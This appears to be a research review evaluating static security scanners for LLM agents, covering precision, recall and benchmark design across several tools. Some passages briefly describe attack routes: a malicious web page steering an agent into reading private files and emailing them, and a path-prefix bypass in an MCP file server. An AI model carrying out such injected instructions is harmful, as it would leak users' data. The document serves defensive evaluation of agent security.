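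A "true positive" in this study is a field missing from both the configuration and the code, but a missing field isn't always a risk. One example in OpenAI's guide to running agents creates an agent with `Agent(name="Assistant")` and no instructions. A model without a system prompt still answers the user's request, and whether it answers well enough depends on the job. The share of findings worth a developer's time is therefore probably below 54%.

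### The rule that demands a `terminate` tool

The rule behind the 483 findings comes from one way of building a ReAct ("reasoning and acting") agent, in which the model alternates between thinking and calling tools. In Liu's framework, the model leaves this loop by calling a tool named `terminate`, which returns its input unchanged. In the calculus, that tool is the base case of the recursion, where the function does not call itself again. The rule reports an error if `terminate` is missing from the list `mcp.localTools`, because the agent might then loop forever.

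Other frameworks end the loop differently. The OpenAI Agents SDK stops when the model gives its final answer, and so does the Claude Agent SDK, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. Neither needs a `terminate` tool, and adding one would not guarantee that the loop ends, because the model might never call it.

The rule even flags agents that have no loop. In Liu's example, the translator turns a CrewAI agent with the entry `tools: []` into a single model call. The checker still reports a missing `terminate` tool, though in the revised version it lowers the finding to a note.

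That revision sorts the 483 findings into three levels:

| Level | Condition | Configurations |
|---|---|---:|
| Error | No `terminate` tool and no other way of stopping found | 88 |
| Warning | No `terminate` tool, but a step cap such as `max_iter` | 95 |
| Note | CrewAI, LangChain or AutoGen ends the loop itself | 300 |

Liu estimates that about 82% of the original findings were false alarms, which matches the share in the lower two rows, (95 + 300) ÷ 483. Nobody checked these 395 configurations by hand, so the estimate relies on knowledge of how each framework behaves. That is good evidence for most of them, but the 95 capped agents are less clear-cut. The cap rules out an endless loop, so the original message was wrong, but a warning that the agent might be cut off before finishing could still be useful.

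Liu puts the false positive rate for the 88 remaining errors below 5%, which would mean at most four are wrong. No hand audit supports this figure, since none of the 50 findings Liu checked came from this rule, and the paper gives no other count of right and wrong cases.

There is also some reason to expect more than four. The collection has 283 "generic" configurations, which Liu elsewhere treats as examples of agents built directly on a model provider's SDK. In the SDKs from OpenAI and Anthropic, such an agent stops once the model replies without a tool call, and its configuration file wouldn't show this. Liu doesn't report how many of the 88 are generic, so the true rate could be well above 5% or close to it.

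A missing cap is a better reason to warn about some of these agents. According to Anthropic, the Claude Agent SDK has no default limit on turns or spending, so an agent with an open-ended task can run for a long time. A rule that required `max_turns` would address that risk directly.

The revision also lowers the paper's headline figure. With 88 `terminate` errors instead of 483, the four kinds of error in Liu's table total 422. Even if each error were in a different configuration, they would affect at most 51% of the collection, compared with the 94.1% in the paper's abstract.

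### Reading the Python as well

Liu then added a second program that parses the Python files in the same repository. It looks for assignments such as `system_prompt = "..."`, arguments such as `model_name="gpt-4"`, class attributes, and framework-specific calls such as `ChatOpenAI()`. When it finds something that matches the flagged field, the checker lowers the error to a note. Liu tried this method on the 50 findings from the hand check and on a larger sample of 175.

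| | 50 findings, YAML only | 50 findings, with Python | 175 findings, YAML only | 175 findings, with Python |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct errors | 27 | 27 | 90 | 89 |
| Wrong errors | 23 | 1 | 85 | 0 |
| Lowered to a note | – | 22 | – | 86 |
| Precision | 54% | 96% | 51% | 100% |
| 95% interval | 40–67% | 82–99% | 44–59% | 96–100% |

In the smaller sample, the program lowered 22 of the 23 wrong errors and none of the correct ones. In the larger sample, it lowered all 85 wrong errors and one correct error, which removed a real gap from the list. If the labels are right, removing 85 false alarms would be worth losing one correct finding in 90.

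The labels are the weak point. For the 50 findings, Liu had read the repositories, but had also seen where the missing values were before testing a program designed to find them. Of the 175 findings, 100 came from other frameworks and 75 from CrewAI. Liu labelled the CrewAI findings from knowledge of the framework rather than by inspecting each repository, assuming that CrewAI projects always define their tools in Python.

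This makes CrewAI's rise from 5% to 100% much less impressive than it looks. If findings are labeled wrong based on a general assumption about CrewAI, a checker built on the same assumption will match the labels. The 100% also rests on only about four findings (5% of 75).

The premise that an agent's tools must be defined in Python holds for many older projects but not for all. On CrewAI's forum, someone replied in *Which Task and Agent Attributes Can Be Put in the YAML File?* that developers can put every agent parameter in YAML, although the person asking had tried this with tools and failed. Newer projects use the JSONC layout, where CrewAI accepts any public agent field, including the tools, the model and the step cap. A checker built on the premise would fail to flag a JSONC file from which the developer had forgotten the tools.

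The two samples differ widely by type of finding, although Liu describes them as consistent because their YAML-only precision is similar, at 54% and 51%. Prompt findings were right 39% of the time in the first sample and 83% in the second, while step-cap findings fell from 71% to 24%. The first sample excluded CrewAI and had a precision of 54%, but in the second, precision was 87% for generic configurations and 85% for AutoGen. The second sample's total is only 51% because it includes CrewAI, where precision was 5%, and a different mix would have changed that total. The CrewAI result also contradicts Liu's claim that 54% is a lower bound for checkers that read only configuration files.

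### Does the value reach this agent?

Finding a value somewhere in the repository doesn't show that the flagged agent uses it. In the two-agent CrewAI project above, a checker that only searches for `tools=` would find the researcher's list and treat the analyst as having tools too. That error is harmless here, but suppose one agent has a cap of 10 steps and another has none, in a framework that sets no cap by default. A checker that searches this way would find the first agent's cap and fail to flag the second agent. This is the same mistake as accepting the word "approval" anywhere in a file, but across a whole repository.

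Values can also come from code that never runs in production, such as a test file containing `system_prompt = "You are a test assistant"` or an abandoned example that names a model. Liu lists robust import resolution and tracking of data between modules as future work, so the prototype evidently does not do either in general.

The scores don't measure how often a repository search mistakes another agent's setting for the missing one. Liu counted a finding as correct if the field was missing from both the YAML and the code. When the code contains no such value, the search has nothing to mistake for the missing setting. The difficult case is a repository that contains the value for a different agent, and Liu does not say how the reviewer would have labelled it. A useful test would take projects with several agents and remove a setting from one agent while keeping it for the others.

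### Planted faults and a proof

In a controlled experiment, Liu's checker found all 42 faults and raised no false alarms on the ten original configurations. Liu wrote these working configurations by hand and introduced five kinds of fault: removing `terminate`, emptying the prompt, removing the model, setting the step cap to zero, and emptying the list of routes in an agent that forwards requests. Eight of the 50 combinations of configuration and fault made no sense, such as removing `terminate` from an agent without a loop, which left 42.

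This shows that the rules do what their author intended. But Liu removed each setting from the only place that defined it. The experiment contained no Python file that could have supplied the value, so it did not test the situation that caused the 23 wrong findings. Ten clean configurations are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because even with no false alarms the 95% interval reaches up to 28%.

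The proof has a similar limit. By Liu's soundness theorem, whenever the checker reports an error, the configuration has a defect as the calculus defines it. Liu argues that an empty prompt is a defect because it leaves the agent's behaviour undefined. But the theorem applies to the translated program, which is produced from the configuration file alone. Liu tested the translation instead of proving it correct, because YAML has no formal semantics. If a prompt is in `prompts.py`, the translated program lacks one, and the theorem holds even though the running agent has a prompt.

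In the hand check, 19 of the 36 findings for the prompt and model fields were wrong because the project supplied the value elsewhere. Yet according to a stronger corollary, every error from the revised rules, including those for prompt and model, is a genuine defect that the framework cannot compensate for.

### A checker that starts from the code

The results look better when a checker starts from the call to the model. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that parses Python files one at a time and looks for poor practices, such as a model call with no limit on output length or waiting time. Seven people labelled 381 files from 692 open-source projects without seeing the tool's output, and their agreement was high (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Of the 214 problems the tool reported, 183 were correct (85.5% precision), and it missed 55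 others (76.9% recall). The abstract gives 91.3% precision and 71.8% recall, which do not match these counts.

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues sorted the tool's 86 errors (31 false alarms and 55 misses) by the information the tool lacked. In 60 cases, the tool failed to trace a value through a variable, a wrapper or another file. In 14, the project supplied the setting at run time or in a separate configuration layer, and in 12, the answer depended on which path the program took. The paper doesn't split each cause into false alarms and misses. Even if every false alarm came from a setting in another file, such settings would account for 31 of 214 findings (14%), compared with 46% in Liu's hand check.

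The contrast is greatest for system prompts. All 16 findings from the rule for missing system messages were correct, and the rule missed only one case. It checks either the list of messages passed to the model, where developers normally put the system message, or a settings dictionary in the same file. Liu's prompt rule checks a YAML file for much the same omission, and 39% of its findings were correct. Sixteen findings are not many, and the two studies used different projects, but the choice of file probably explains much of the gap.

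Limits on model calls were harder, with 18 of 23 findings correct. One example from Chenail-Larcher and colleagues shows why a better search would not always help:

```python
def get_llm():
    if os.getenv("LLM_BOUNDED_MODE", "1") == "1":
        return BoundedOpenAI()
    return OpenAI()
```

Unlike `OpenAI`, `BoundedOpenAI` adds a time limit and an output limit to each call. For the same code, a warning about missing limits is a false alarm on a machine that uses the default and correct on one where someone has set the variable to `0`.

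Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. The tool flags a call that doesn't set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The paper counts this as a false alarm because another file creates the client with a header called `x-temperature`. But OpenAI's API reads the temperature from the request body. Unless an intermediate server translates the header, it has no effect and the warning was right.

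### Paths checked in another file

The missing piece can also be a safety check. AgentShield scans MCP servers and other agent extensions, and its *Real-World Validation Report* (2026) covers a scan of seven reference servers from the Model Context Protocol project. The scanner raised 54 warnings of arbitrary file access on the server that gives agents access to files, and the report classes all of them as false. The server's public functions, in `index.ts`, pass each path through `validatePath()` before calling a helper in `lib.ts` that reads the file. The scanner examined one file at a time, so the helper appeared to open any path.

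That explanation covers only eight of the 54 warnings. The other 46 were in test files, which read and write temporary files on purpose. A scanner that followed paths perfectly between files would still need to recognise tests. Across all seven servers, the developers counted about 90 false positives in 170 findings, mostly in test files.

The next version of AgentShield traced validation across files, so it treats a helper's argument as safe if every call to the helper passes a validated path. In a small imitation of the file server, all the file-access warnings disappeared. On the real server, the count fell only from 54 to 48. Five warnings remained after the developers excluded test files, although they had expected the new analysis to remove all warnings from the production code. The report gives the final number of false positives across all seven servers as about one. But the report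 had earlier classified every warning in the group containing those five as false, so either some of them were real or the final count is too low.

According to AgentShield's development notes, the new analysis recognises the names of known checking functions, such as `validatePath`. It does not establish that the function checks the path correctly, and on this server the function once failed to do so. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how links inside a permitted folder could give access to files outside it. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes a second flaw, in which a path could pass the check because it began with the same characters as a permitted folder's path. If the server allowed `/data/team`, for example, a file in `/data/team-private` could get through.

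The server's maintainers fixed both flaws in July 2025, seven months before the AgentShield scan. If someone had run the newer scanner on the older server, it could have dropped warnings about file access because `validatePath()` came first, even though an agent could still read files outside the permitted folders.

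## How many risks do scanners of agent code find, and how many reports are wrong?

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit, their scanner for Python agents, on 22 samples of agent code and settings containing 42 known faults. It found 40 of them and raised six false alarms. They also ran two general security scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, which raised no false alarms but missed most of the faults.

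| | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faults found | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| Faults missed | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Published precision | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Published recall | 95% | 24% | 30% |

Bandit's figures add up to 37 faults instead of 42, probably because they come from an earlier version of the benchmark. *Security linting for AI agents*, on the agent-audit website, gives results for that version, which had 19 samples. Its percentages fit 37 faults, of which Agent Audit found 35, Bandit 11 and Semgrep 10. Zhang and colleagues apparently added three samples with five faults and kept the old result for Bandit. Over all 42 faults, Bandit's recall would be between 26%, if it found none of the new ones, and 38%, if it found all five, still far below Agent Audit's.

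Much of the gap comes from faults that the general scanners don't look for. Ten of the 42 faults are in MCP settings, and neither general scanner found any of them. Semgrep found only one of the 12 stored credentials. The gap is smaller for injection and code execution, which general scanners have rules for. In the earlier version of the benchmark, Agent Audit found all of these faults, Bandit found 69% and Semgrep found 56%.

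### Precision on MCP settings

All six of Agent Audit's false alarms came from its rules for MCP settings. It also found all ten faults of this kind. If each fault produced one finding, precision splits as follows:

- MCP settings: 10 ÷ (10 + 6) = 62.5%
- everything else: 30 ÷ (30 + 0) = 100%
- overall: 40 ÷ (40 + 6) = 87.0%

Zhang and colleagues give only the overall figure of 87%. The estimate of about 63% rests on 16 findings, so its 95% interval is wide, from 39% to 82%. It is still a better guide for a developer who wants to scan an MCP settings file, because the overall figure depends on how many MCP samples the benchmark contains.

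The MCP rules check for problems such as broad file access, unverified servers, missing authentication and missing sandboxing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to safe patterns that the rules flagged as faults, but do not describe individual cases. Developers often set up a sandbox outside the MCP file, for example in the container that runs the server, so some of the six false alarms may have been misplaced anchors.

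The benchmark's method of matching findings to faults also favours its own developers. A finding counts if its line number and the end of its file path agree with the list. Suppose the list places a missing authentication setting on the line with the server's address, but another scanner reports it on the line with the server's name. Under strict matching, that scanner gets one miss and one false alarm for a correct finding. Agent Audit's developers wrote both the rules and the benchmark, so they could easily avoid such mismatches.

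The 95% recall also doesn't cover two of the most common kinds of rule, those for missing step limits and missing human approval. Agent Audit has both, but the benchmark's three groups of faults are injection and code execution, MCP components, and data and authentication. A scanner could do well on all three and still raise a false alarm for every agent whose developer set the step limit in the call that runs the agent.

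### Agent Audit on Langflow and Aider

Agent Audit has done worse on projects that its developers didn't choose. Firmis' *We Benchmarked 10 Agent Security Scanners Across 42 Repos* (2026) is weak evidence of this, because it ranks the vendor's own product first, uses an AI model as the judge and doesn't follow its own formula for precision. Academic researchers have since tested Agent Audit too.

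In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool of the same name with Agent Audit and with AgentFuzz, which sends test prompts to a running agent. They ran the comparison on Langflow, a program for building agents, and Aider, a coding assistant, and checked the reported faults by hand.

| Confirmed faults | Agent Audit | AgentFuzz | AgentLens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Langflow | 0 | 3 | 11 |
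| Aider | 3 | 0 | 8 |

Lv and colleagues found many false positives among Agent Audit's reports. For example, the tool flagged dummy keys in test files as stored credentials, even though it is designed to assign lower confidence to matches in such files. The comparison doesn't give the total number of reports, so precision can't be calculated from it.

Lv and colleagues also had a rival tool to promote, and they applied a stricter standard than Zhang and colleagues, wanting evidence that a fault was reachable and harmful when the agent ran. An overly broad permission can be worth removing even if nobody manages to exploit it during a test. Still, the 11 faults that AgentLens found in Langflow were real, and Agent Audit found none of them. AgentLens takes much longer because it reads the code, writes attacks and tries them on the running agent. In its main test on five agents, including Aider,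 it averaged 40 minutes per agent, while Agent Audit usually finishes in about a second.

### Real paths to harmless tools

Wang and colleagues ran their analyser, AgentFlow, on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub to find prompt-to-tool risks, in which text from a prompt can influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool. It reported 4,357 of these risks in 238 projects (4.4% of those scanned). In 129 of the 238, the agent could send data to external recipients, for example by email.

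Two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 of the reports and judged 73 of them correct. That gives a precision of 73%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 81%. In 25 of the 27 wrong reports, AgentFlow had traced a real path from the prompt to the tool, but the researchers considered the operation at the end harmless:

- 13 tools read files but could not change or delete them.
- 7 tools ran database queries that only read data.
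- 5 tools were restricted calculators that could not run general code.

The graph was therefore right in at least 98 of the 100 cases, and most of the errors came from the list of dangerous operations. Wang and colleagues suggest checking, for instance, whether the code opens a file for reading or writing, which would be a small change compared with the work of connecting agents to their tools.

Reading a file may be harmful, though. If the same agent can also send email, a malicious web page could make it read a private file and mail the contents to a stranger. Lv and colleagues count a fault of this kind in the agent framework MetaGPT as a vulnerability. The fault let a user make the agent read files outside its workspace, and it has an entry in the public CVE database. Counting the 13 file-reading tools as real risks would raise AgentFlow's precision by 13 points to 86%, so reviewers who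 agree on everything the code does can still report different precision figures.

None of the 25 explained errors involves an approval step, although AgentFlow's query reports a tool even when a person has to approve each call. Either the sample contained almost no such tools, or the reviewers counted them as risks anyway. If the reviewers counted them as risks, the precision would be lower than 73% for developers who already require approval.

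AgentFlow flagged 1% of CrewAI projects (10 of 947), 3% of LangChain and LangGraph projects (133 of 3,823), 14% of OpenAI SDK projects (63 of 442) and 18% of LlamaIndex projects (27 of 146). Its catalogue covers far fewer constructs for CrewAI than for the OpenAI SDK, so it may miss more of the paths in CrewAI projects, and their lower share doesn't show that they are safer.

### Nine missed risks among 100 agents

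Wang and colleagues also looked for missed risks by inspecting 100 agents that had privileged tools but no AgentFlow report. Nine were at risk, and AgentFlow had missed them mainly because developers had wrapped commands in their own functions, attached tools while the program was running, or used LangGraph's own ways of connecting tools and state.

It's tempting to subtract 9% from 100% and call the result a recall of 91%. But recall is the share of risky agents that the tool reports, while the nine cases give the share of unreported agents that are risky. To get from one to the other, one would need to know how many unreported agents there are. Suppose AgentFlow had correctly reported 1,000 risky agents:

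| Unreported agents with privileged tools | Missed risks at 9% | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 90 | 1,000 ÷ 1,090 = 92% |
| 10,000 | 900 | 1,000 ÷ 1,900 = 53% |

Wang and colleagues give neither number. They count reports by path, and one agent can have many paths, so the 4,357 reports don't show how many agents are risky either. The 9% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%.

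The 100 unreported agents provide a comparison group. The reviewers found a risk in 73% of the reports but in only 9% of the unreported agents. Although these percentages are measured in different units (reports and agents), the gap is large enough to show that an AgentFlow report is a good reason to look at an agent.

### An early scanner for broken agents

Agentable, one of the first static checkers for agents, looks mostly for faults that make an agent crash or misbehave. Ning, Chen and colleagues started with 6,854 posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow for *Defining and Detecting the Defects of the Large Language Model-based Autonomous Agents* (2024). They kept 331 with a clear cause and an accepted answer, and sorted the problems into eight types, such as a tool with an empty description, a missing API key, and code that fails when the model's reply has the wrong format. The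 study appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2026, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

Agentable turns a project into a code property graph, which combines the syntax tree with the order in which statements run and the flow of data between them. It then searches the graph for the code that sets up the model, the agent and its tools. It uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for checks that can't be done with a fixed pattern, such as whether a tool's description fits its code. The analysis took an average of 49 minutes per project.

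Agentable reported 889 defects in 84 GitHub projects. Ning and colleagues checked a sample of 339 and judged 301 correct, a precision of 88.8%. Of the 339, 75 were warnings that a tool and the agent use the same software package. Agentable can't tell whether the two need incompatible versions. Ning and colleagues write that these reports do not necessarily indicate defects, but they counted all 75 as correct. Without them, precision is 226/264, or 86%. If none of the 75 involved an actual conflict, 67% of the sampled reports would be real defects.

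Agentable's false alarms had two main causes, both problems of finding the right object. Some projects wrap the agent in so many layers of general-purpose classes that Agentable could not find where the program creates it. Others offer several ways of controlling an agent, and Agentable reported defects in ones the developer had not selected.

To measure recall, Ning and colleagues made 78 versions of a single open-source agent, each with one planted defect. Agentable found 71 of the defects, or 91%. They based the planted defects on what Agentable had reported in real projects and chose the number of each type to match, so defects that Agentable tends to overlook were unlikely to enter the test. The 78 versions also share one code base, so the test provides little evidence of how well Agentable works on agents built in unfamiliar ways.

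Some of Agentable's rules are outdated. One reports a defect if a call to the model lacks a stop word, which is text that makes the model pause so that the program can run a tool. In current SDKs, the model returns a structured tool call, so the stop word is unnecessary. None of the eight defect types covers missing approvals or excessive permissions.

### Flagged and unflagged programs

A precision of 60% sounds useful, but not if 60% of all programs are insecure. A tool that picked programs at random would then do just as well. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, made this comparison for Semgrep and Bandit on ordinary Python programs written by language models. They counted only programs that worked, and used three benchmarks with different tests of security:

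- SecEvalPlus runs security tests on short programs.
- BaxBench attacks running web applications.
- RiskyPy contains tasks whose solutions tend to trigger Semgrep or Bandit, and an AI judge decides whether each program is secure.

The table shows how often flagged and unflagged programs were insecure, calculated from the published percentages. It covers two of the three models and combines three runs of each task.

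| Benchmark | Model | Insecure among flagged | Insecure among unflagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 9 of 12 (75%) | 206 of 335 (61%) |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 12 of 15 (80%) | 215 of 265 (81%) |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 22 of 57 (39%) | 46 of 109 (42%) |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 17 of 25 (68%) | 24 of 42 (57%) |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 90 of 189 (48%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
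| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 85 of 139 (61%) | 20 of 42 (48%) |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers found at most 5.6% of the insecure programs. On BaxBench, flags on DeepSeek's code did not help identify exploitable applications, since attackers could exploit unflagged ones slightly more often than flagged ones.

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the analysers' flags identify insecure code barely better than chance. For RiskyPy, this is a little too harsh. They compare the 48% precision on DeepSeek's programs with the 45% of all its programs that were insecure. But the analysers flagged 90% of the programs, so precision would have been only 51% even if they had flagged every insecure one. The unflagged programs are a better comparison, and a smaller share of them was insecure, although there were only 22.

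One rule causes many of the false alarms on BaxBench. It warns when a web server accepts connections on all network addresses, which can expose the server to strangers. BaxBench requires this setting because the server runs inside a container and the tests could not reach it otherwise. The container's network settings determine who can connect, and the rule doesn't check them.

Lunghi and colleagues also passed the warnings to the models while they were writing the code. The instructions told the models to ignore any advice that conflicted with the task, but the models still removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases. On RiskyPy, four methods of passing on warnings significantly increased the share of working programs without flags in all 12 comparisons with the original code. According to the AI judge, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two of the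 12. A team that measures progress by counting warnings could therefore see a large improvement with little gain in security.

Ordinary analysers have done better in other tests. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people checked model-written code by hand and found 39% of the samples vulnerable. Semgrep found 54% of the vulnerable samples, with a precision of 52%. CodeQL, which can follow data between functions, found only 34% but had a precision of 67%. Both were more precise than random selection. For agent permissions, *CatchBench* (2026) found that rules did slightly better than flagging everything, with an F1 of 0.654 against 0.601.

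Apart from CatchBench, these tests used ordinary programs instead of agents, so their results don't directly measure agent scanners. They do show that the test of Agent Audit lacks a comparison between the tool's 87% precision and the precision of randomly placed findings.

### High recall on old faults, low precision on current code

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* avoids one weakness of planted faults by using 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. The researchers wrote rules from the 229 advisories published before April 2026 and tested them on the 217 that came later. They added these rules to Semgrep and CodeQL:

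| Recall on the 217 later advisories | Standard rules | With agent-specific rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Recall on the later advisories was within four percentage points of recall on the earlier ones, so the researchers had not simply fitted their rules to known cases. But all the advisories come from one project, and the rules may do worse on an agent with different code.

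The test's standard for detection is also very loose. An advisory counts as detected if a tool reports anything in a file that the developers changed to fix the fault, even if the report concerns a different problem. The researchers scanned only snapshots of the changed files, so almost any finding would count, and a rule that flagged every file would have had a recall of 100%.

Such broad rules produced mostly false positives on OpenClaw's full code in June 2026. The researchers checked 25 findings from each of the two tools, and only three in each sample were correct. Precision for the two samples together was 12% (95% interval 6% to 24%), or about one real fault in every eight findings.

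### Who chose and judged the cases

The scores come from tests with very different designs:

| Test | Who chose the cases | Who judged them | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The tool's developers | Experts who annotated the faults | Same file and line as a listed fault |
| Wang and colleagues | The developers, from a GitHub search and then from the tool's reports | Two of the developers | A prompt could trigger a harmful operation |
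| Ning and colleagues, real projects | The developers, from popular GitHub projects | Two of the developers, with a third for disputes | The reviewers agreed with the report |
| Ning and colleagues, planted defects | The developers, guided by earlier reports | The developers | The tool found the planted defect |
| Lunghi and colleagues | The makers of three benchmarks | Security tests, live attacks or an AI judge | Any flag on an insecure program |
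| *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* | The researchers, from published advisories | OpenClaw's maintainers and advisory reviewers; the researchers for current code | Any finding in a file changed by the fix; for current code, a real fault |
| Lv and colleagues | The developers of a rival tool | The same researchers | Manual checks confirmed the fault |

Ranking tools by these scores would make little sense, because a report on the wrong line of the right file would probably count as a false alarm in Zhang and colleagues' test but as a success in the OpenClaw test.

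The choice of cases matters at least as much. Several of the tests included Semgrep, and its recall ranged from almost zero to nearly complete. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) also reports a result for 100 agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular task.

| Cases | Recall |
|---|---:|
| SecEvalPlus, together with Bandit | 4–6% |
| Later OpenClaw advisories | 22% |
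| Agent Audit's benchmark | 24% |
| Model-written code checked by hand | 54% |
| Agent skills, half of them vulnerable | 64% |
| RiskyPy, together with Bandit | 80–94% |

Differences in versions and rule sets can't explain most of this range. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Semgrep or Bandit had flagged a solution, so high recall was almost guaranteed. Many faults in SecEvalPlus have no recognisable pattern in the code. Even on the agent skills, Semgrep found none of the prompt injections.

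Labels can be wrong as well. Two experts whom Lunghi and colleagues asked to judge the same 50 programs from RiskyPy agreed on only 33. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rechecked 157 skills that an earlier dataset had labelled malicious and confirmed 95. Many of the others were only risky or suspicious, or were harmless. Under the old labels, a scanner that correctly passed a harmless skill would be counted as having missed a malicious one.

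Scanners also differ on skills. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners gave different verdicts on 38% of the skills in a public collection (23,702 of 61,990).

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors of malicious skills on their corrected data. The best one that a public collection uses missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. Most skills in a public collection are probably harmless, so false warnings can far outnumber correct ones. If 100 out of 10,000 skills were malicious, the detector would catch 95 of them and flag about 1,760 harmless ones, so 95% of its warnings would be wrong.

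## Do scanners pick out excessive permissions better than flagging every permission?

An agent that summarises web pages has no reason to delete files. If its configuration includes a `delete_file` tool, that permission is excessive, and a malicious web page could trick the agent into using it. A checker can read the list of tools before the agent starts, but it must also work out which of them the task requires. *CatchBench* tests how well keyword rules and a language model do this, and compares them with a trivial method that flags every permission. Its lead author, Yue Zhao, also worked on Agent Audit with Zhang and colleagues, but Agent Audit is not among the scanners tested.

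### Evidence before, during and after a run

*CatchBench* sorts checks into three stages by the evidence available:

- PRE: the agent's task or role and its configuration, before the run
- LIVE: the steps recorded so far, while the outcome is still unknown
- POST: the complete record of a finished run

Before a run, a checker can look for permissions the task does not need. During the run, it can look for signs that the agent is heading for failure, and afterwards it can look for the step that went wrong. Even with the full records of 126 failed runs, the best of eleven language models identified the decisive mistake in only 45% of them.

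In the permission test, which is part of the first stage, each method receives words from the task description and a list of what the agent may use, and must flag whatever the task does not need. The benchmark calls the listed items capabilities, and most are tools. The records have no field for approval steps, so an email tool that waits for a person's consent is recorded the same way as one that sends immediately.

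### Six sources and four kinds of label

The benchmark contains 1,187 configurations with 6,734 permissions, of which 2,893 (43%) count as excessive.

| Source | Configurations | Permissions | Excessive | Basis for the label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| CrewAI agents from public repositories | 298 | 598 | 24% | Two language models agree |
| Templates for n8n, a workflow tool | 219 | 550 | 8% | Two language models agree |
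| MCP servers from a public registry | 144 | 3,002 | 49% | Two language models agree |
| InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark | 340 | 850 | 60% | The tool's role in the attack |
| Runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent | 130 | 1,554 | 40% | Not used in the recorded run |
| Synthetic cases | 56 | 180 | 62% | Added on purpose |

For the first three sources, a permission counts as excessive only if GPT-5.5 and Claude both judged it unnecessary. InjecAgent's test cases distinguish the tool a user needs from the tools an attacker wants to trigger, and the benchmark counts the attacker's tools as excessive. For SWE-agent, it counts any available tool that was not used in one recorded run. The benchmark's developers made the synthetic cases by adding unnecessary permissions to a minimal set.

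### Five keyword rules

The scanner has five rules, all based on words in the task and in the permissions:

- Excessive permissions: compares the verbs in the task with the level of access. A task that only asks for a summary gives no reason for write access.
- Excessive functionality: compares the subjects. A calendar tool would not match a task about the weather.
- Unrequested impact: looks for high-impact actions that the task does not mention.
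- Sensitive access: looks for access to sensitive information that the task does not mention.
- Privilege escalation: looks for signs that the agent could gain higher privileges than the task mentions.

The combined scanner flags a permission if any of the five rules does. The rules cite risk categories from OWASP and from CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. These citations explain what each rule is meant to find, but they don't show that its keywords find it. According to the *CatchBench* project page, the scanner assumes that a task needs only read access if it is written in a language the keyword lists don't cover, so it flags too many permissions.

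The table gives the pooled results. Some of the counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Findings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag everything | 6,734 | 43% | 100% | 0.601 |
| Excessive permissions | about 2,900 | 50% | 51% | 0.505 |
| Excessive functionality | about 4,300 | 54% | 80% | 0.642 |
| Unrequested impact | 676 | 63% | 15% | 0.240 |
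| Sensitive access | 59 | 76% | 2% | 0.030 |
| Privilege escalation | 37 | 81% | 1% | 0.020 |
| All five rules combined | about 5,150 | 51% | 91% | 0.654 |
| Language model (Llama-3.3-70B) | about 3,600 | 59% | 84% | 0.695 |

The benchmark also includes a simpler scan for risky permission levels. Its precision is 42%, slightly below the 43% from flagging every permission. Permission to run commands may be risky, but a coding agent usually needs it, so a list of risky permissions doesn't reliably show which ones are excessive.

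### What a reviewer gains

Flagging everything has a precision of 2,893 ÷ 6,734, or 43%. For the combined rules, precision follows from the recall of 0.910 and the F1 of 0.654:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.595 ÷ 1.166 = 0.51

In 100 findings from the rules, a reviewer would see about 51 excessive permissions, compared with 43 when every permission is flagged. The rules flag about 1,580 fewer permissions, which reduces the reviewer's work by 23%. About 1,320 of those would have been false alarms. The other 260 are excessive permissions that the reviewer no longer sees, or 9% of all the excessive permissions.

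This gain is real but small for a tool meant to direct a reviewer's attention. The reviewer still has to check about three quarters of all permissions, and nearly half of the findings are wrong. Unflagged permissions are safer, since only about 16% of them are excessive.

The rule for excessive permissions has an F1 of 0.505, well below the 0.601 from flagging every permission. But F1 overrates flagging everything, which guarantees perfect recall and gives a reviewer no information beyond what is in the configuration file. The rule does have some ability to identify excessive permissions, since a random selection of the same number of permissions would have had a precision and recall of about 43% each, and so an F1 of 0.43.

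The three narrow rules could also be useful to a team with little time. The privilege escalation rule was right in 30 of 37 cases, and the sensitive access rule in 45 of 59. Their recall looks very low because the benchmark measures it against every kind of excessive permission. The labels don't separate an unnecessary weather tool from unnecessary administrator rights, so these results can't show how many of the serious cases the narrow rules find.

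The language model, which judged each configuration from scratch instead of sorting a scanner's findings, did better than the rules. On the 1,182 configurations that both judged, its F1 was 0.695, compared with 0.648 for the rules (95% interval for the difference: 0.021 to 0.074). Its precision was 59%, so a reviewer would read about 1.7 findings for each excessive permission, compared with 2.0 for the rules and 2.3 for flagging everything.

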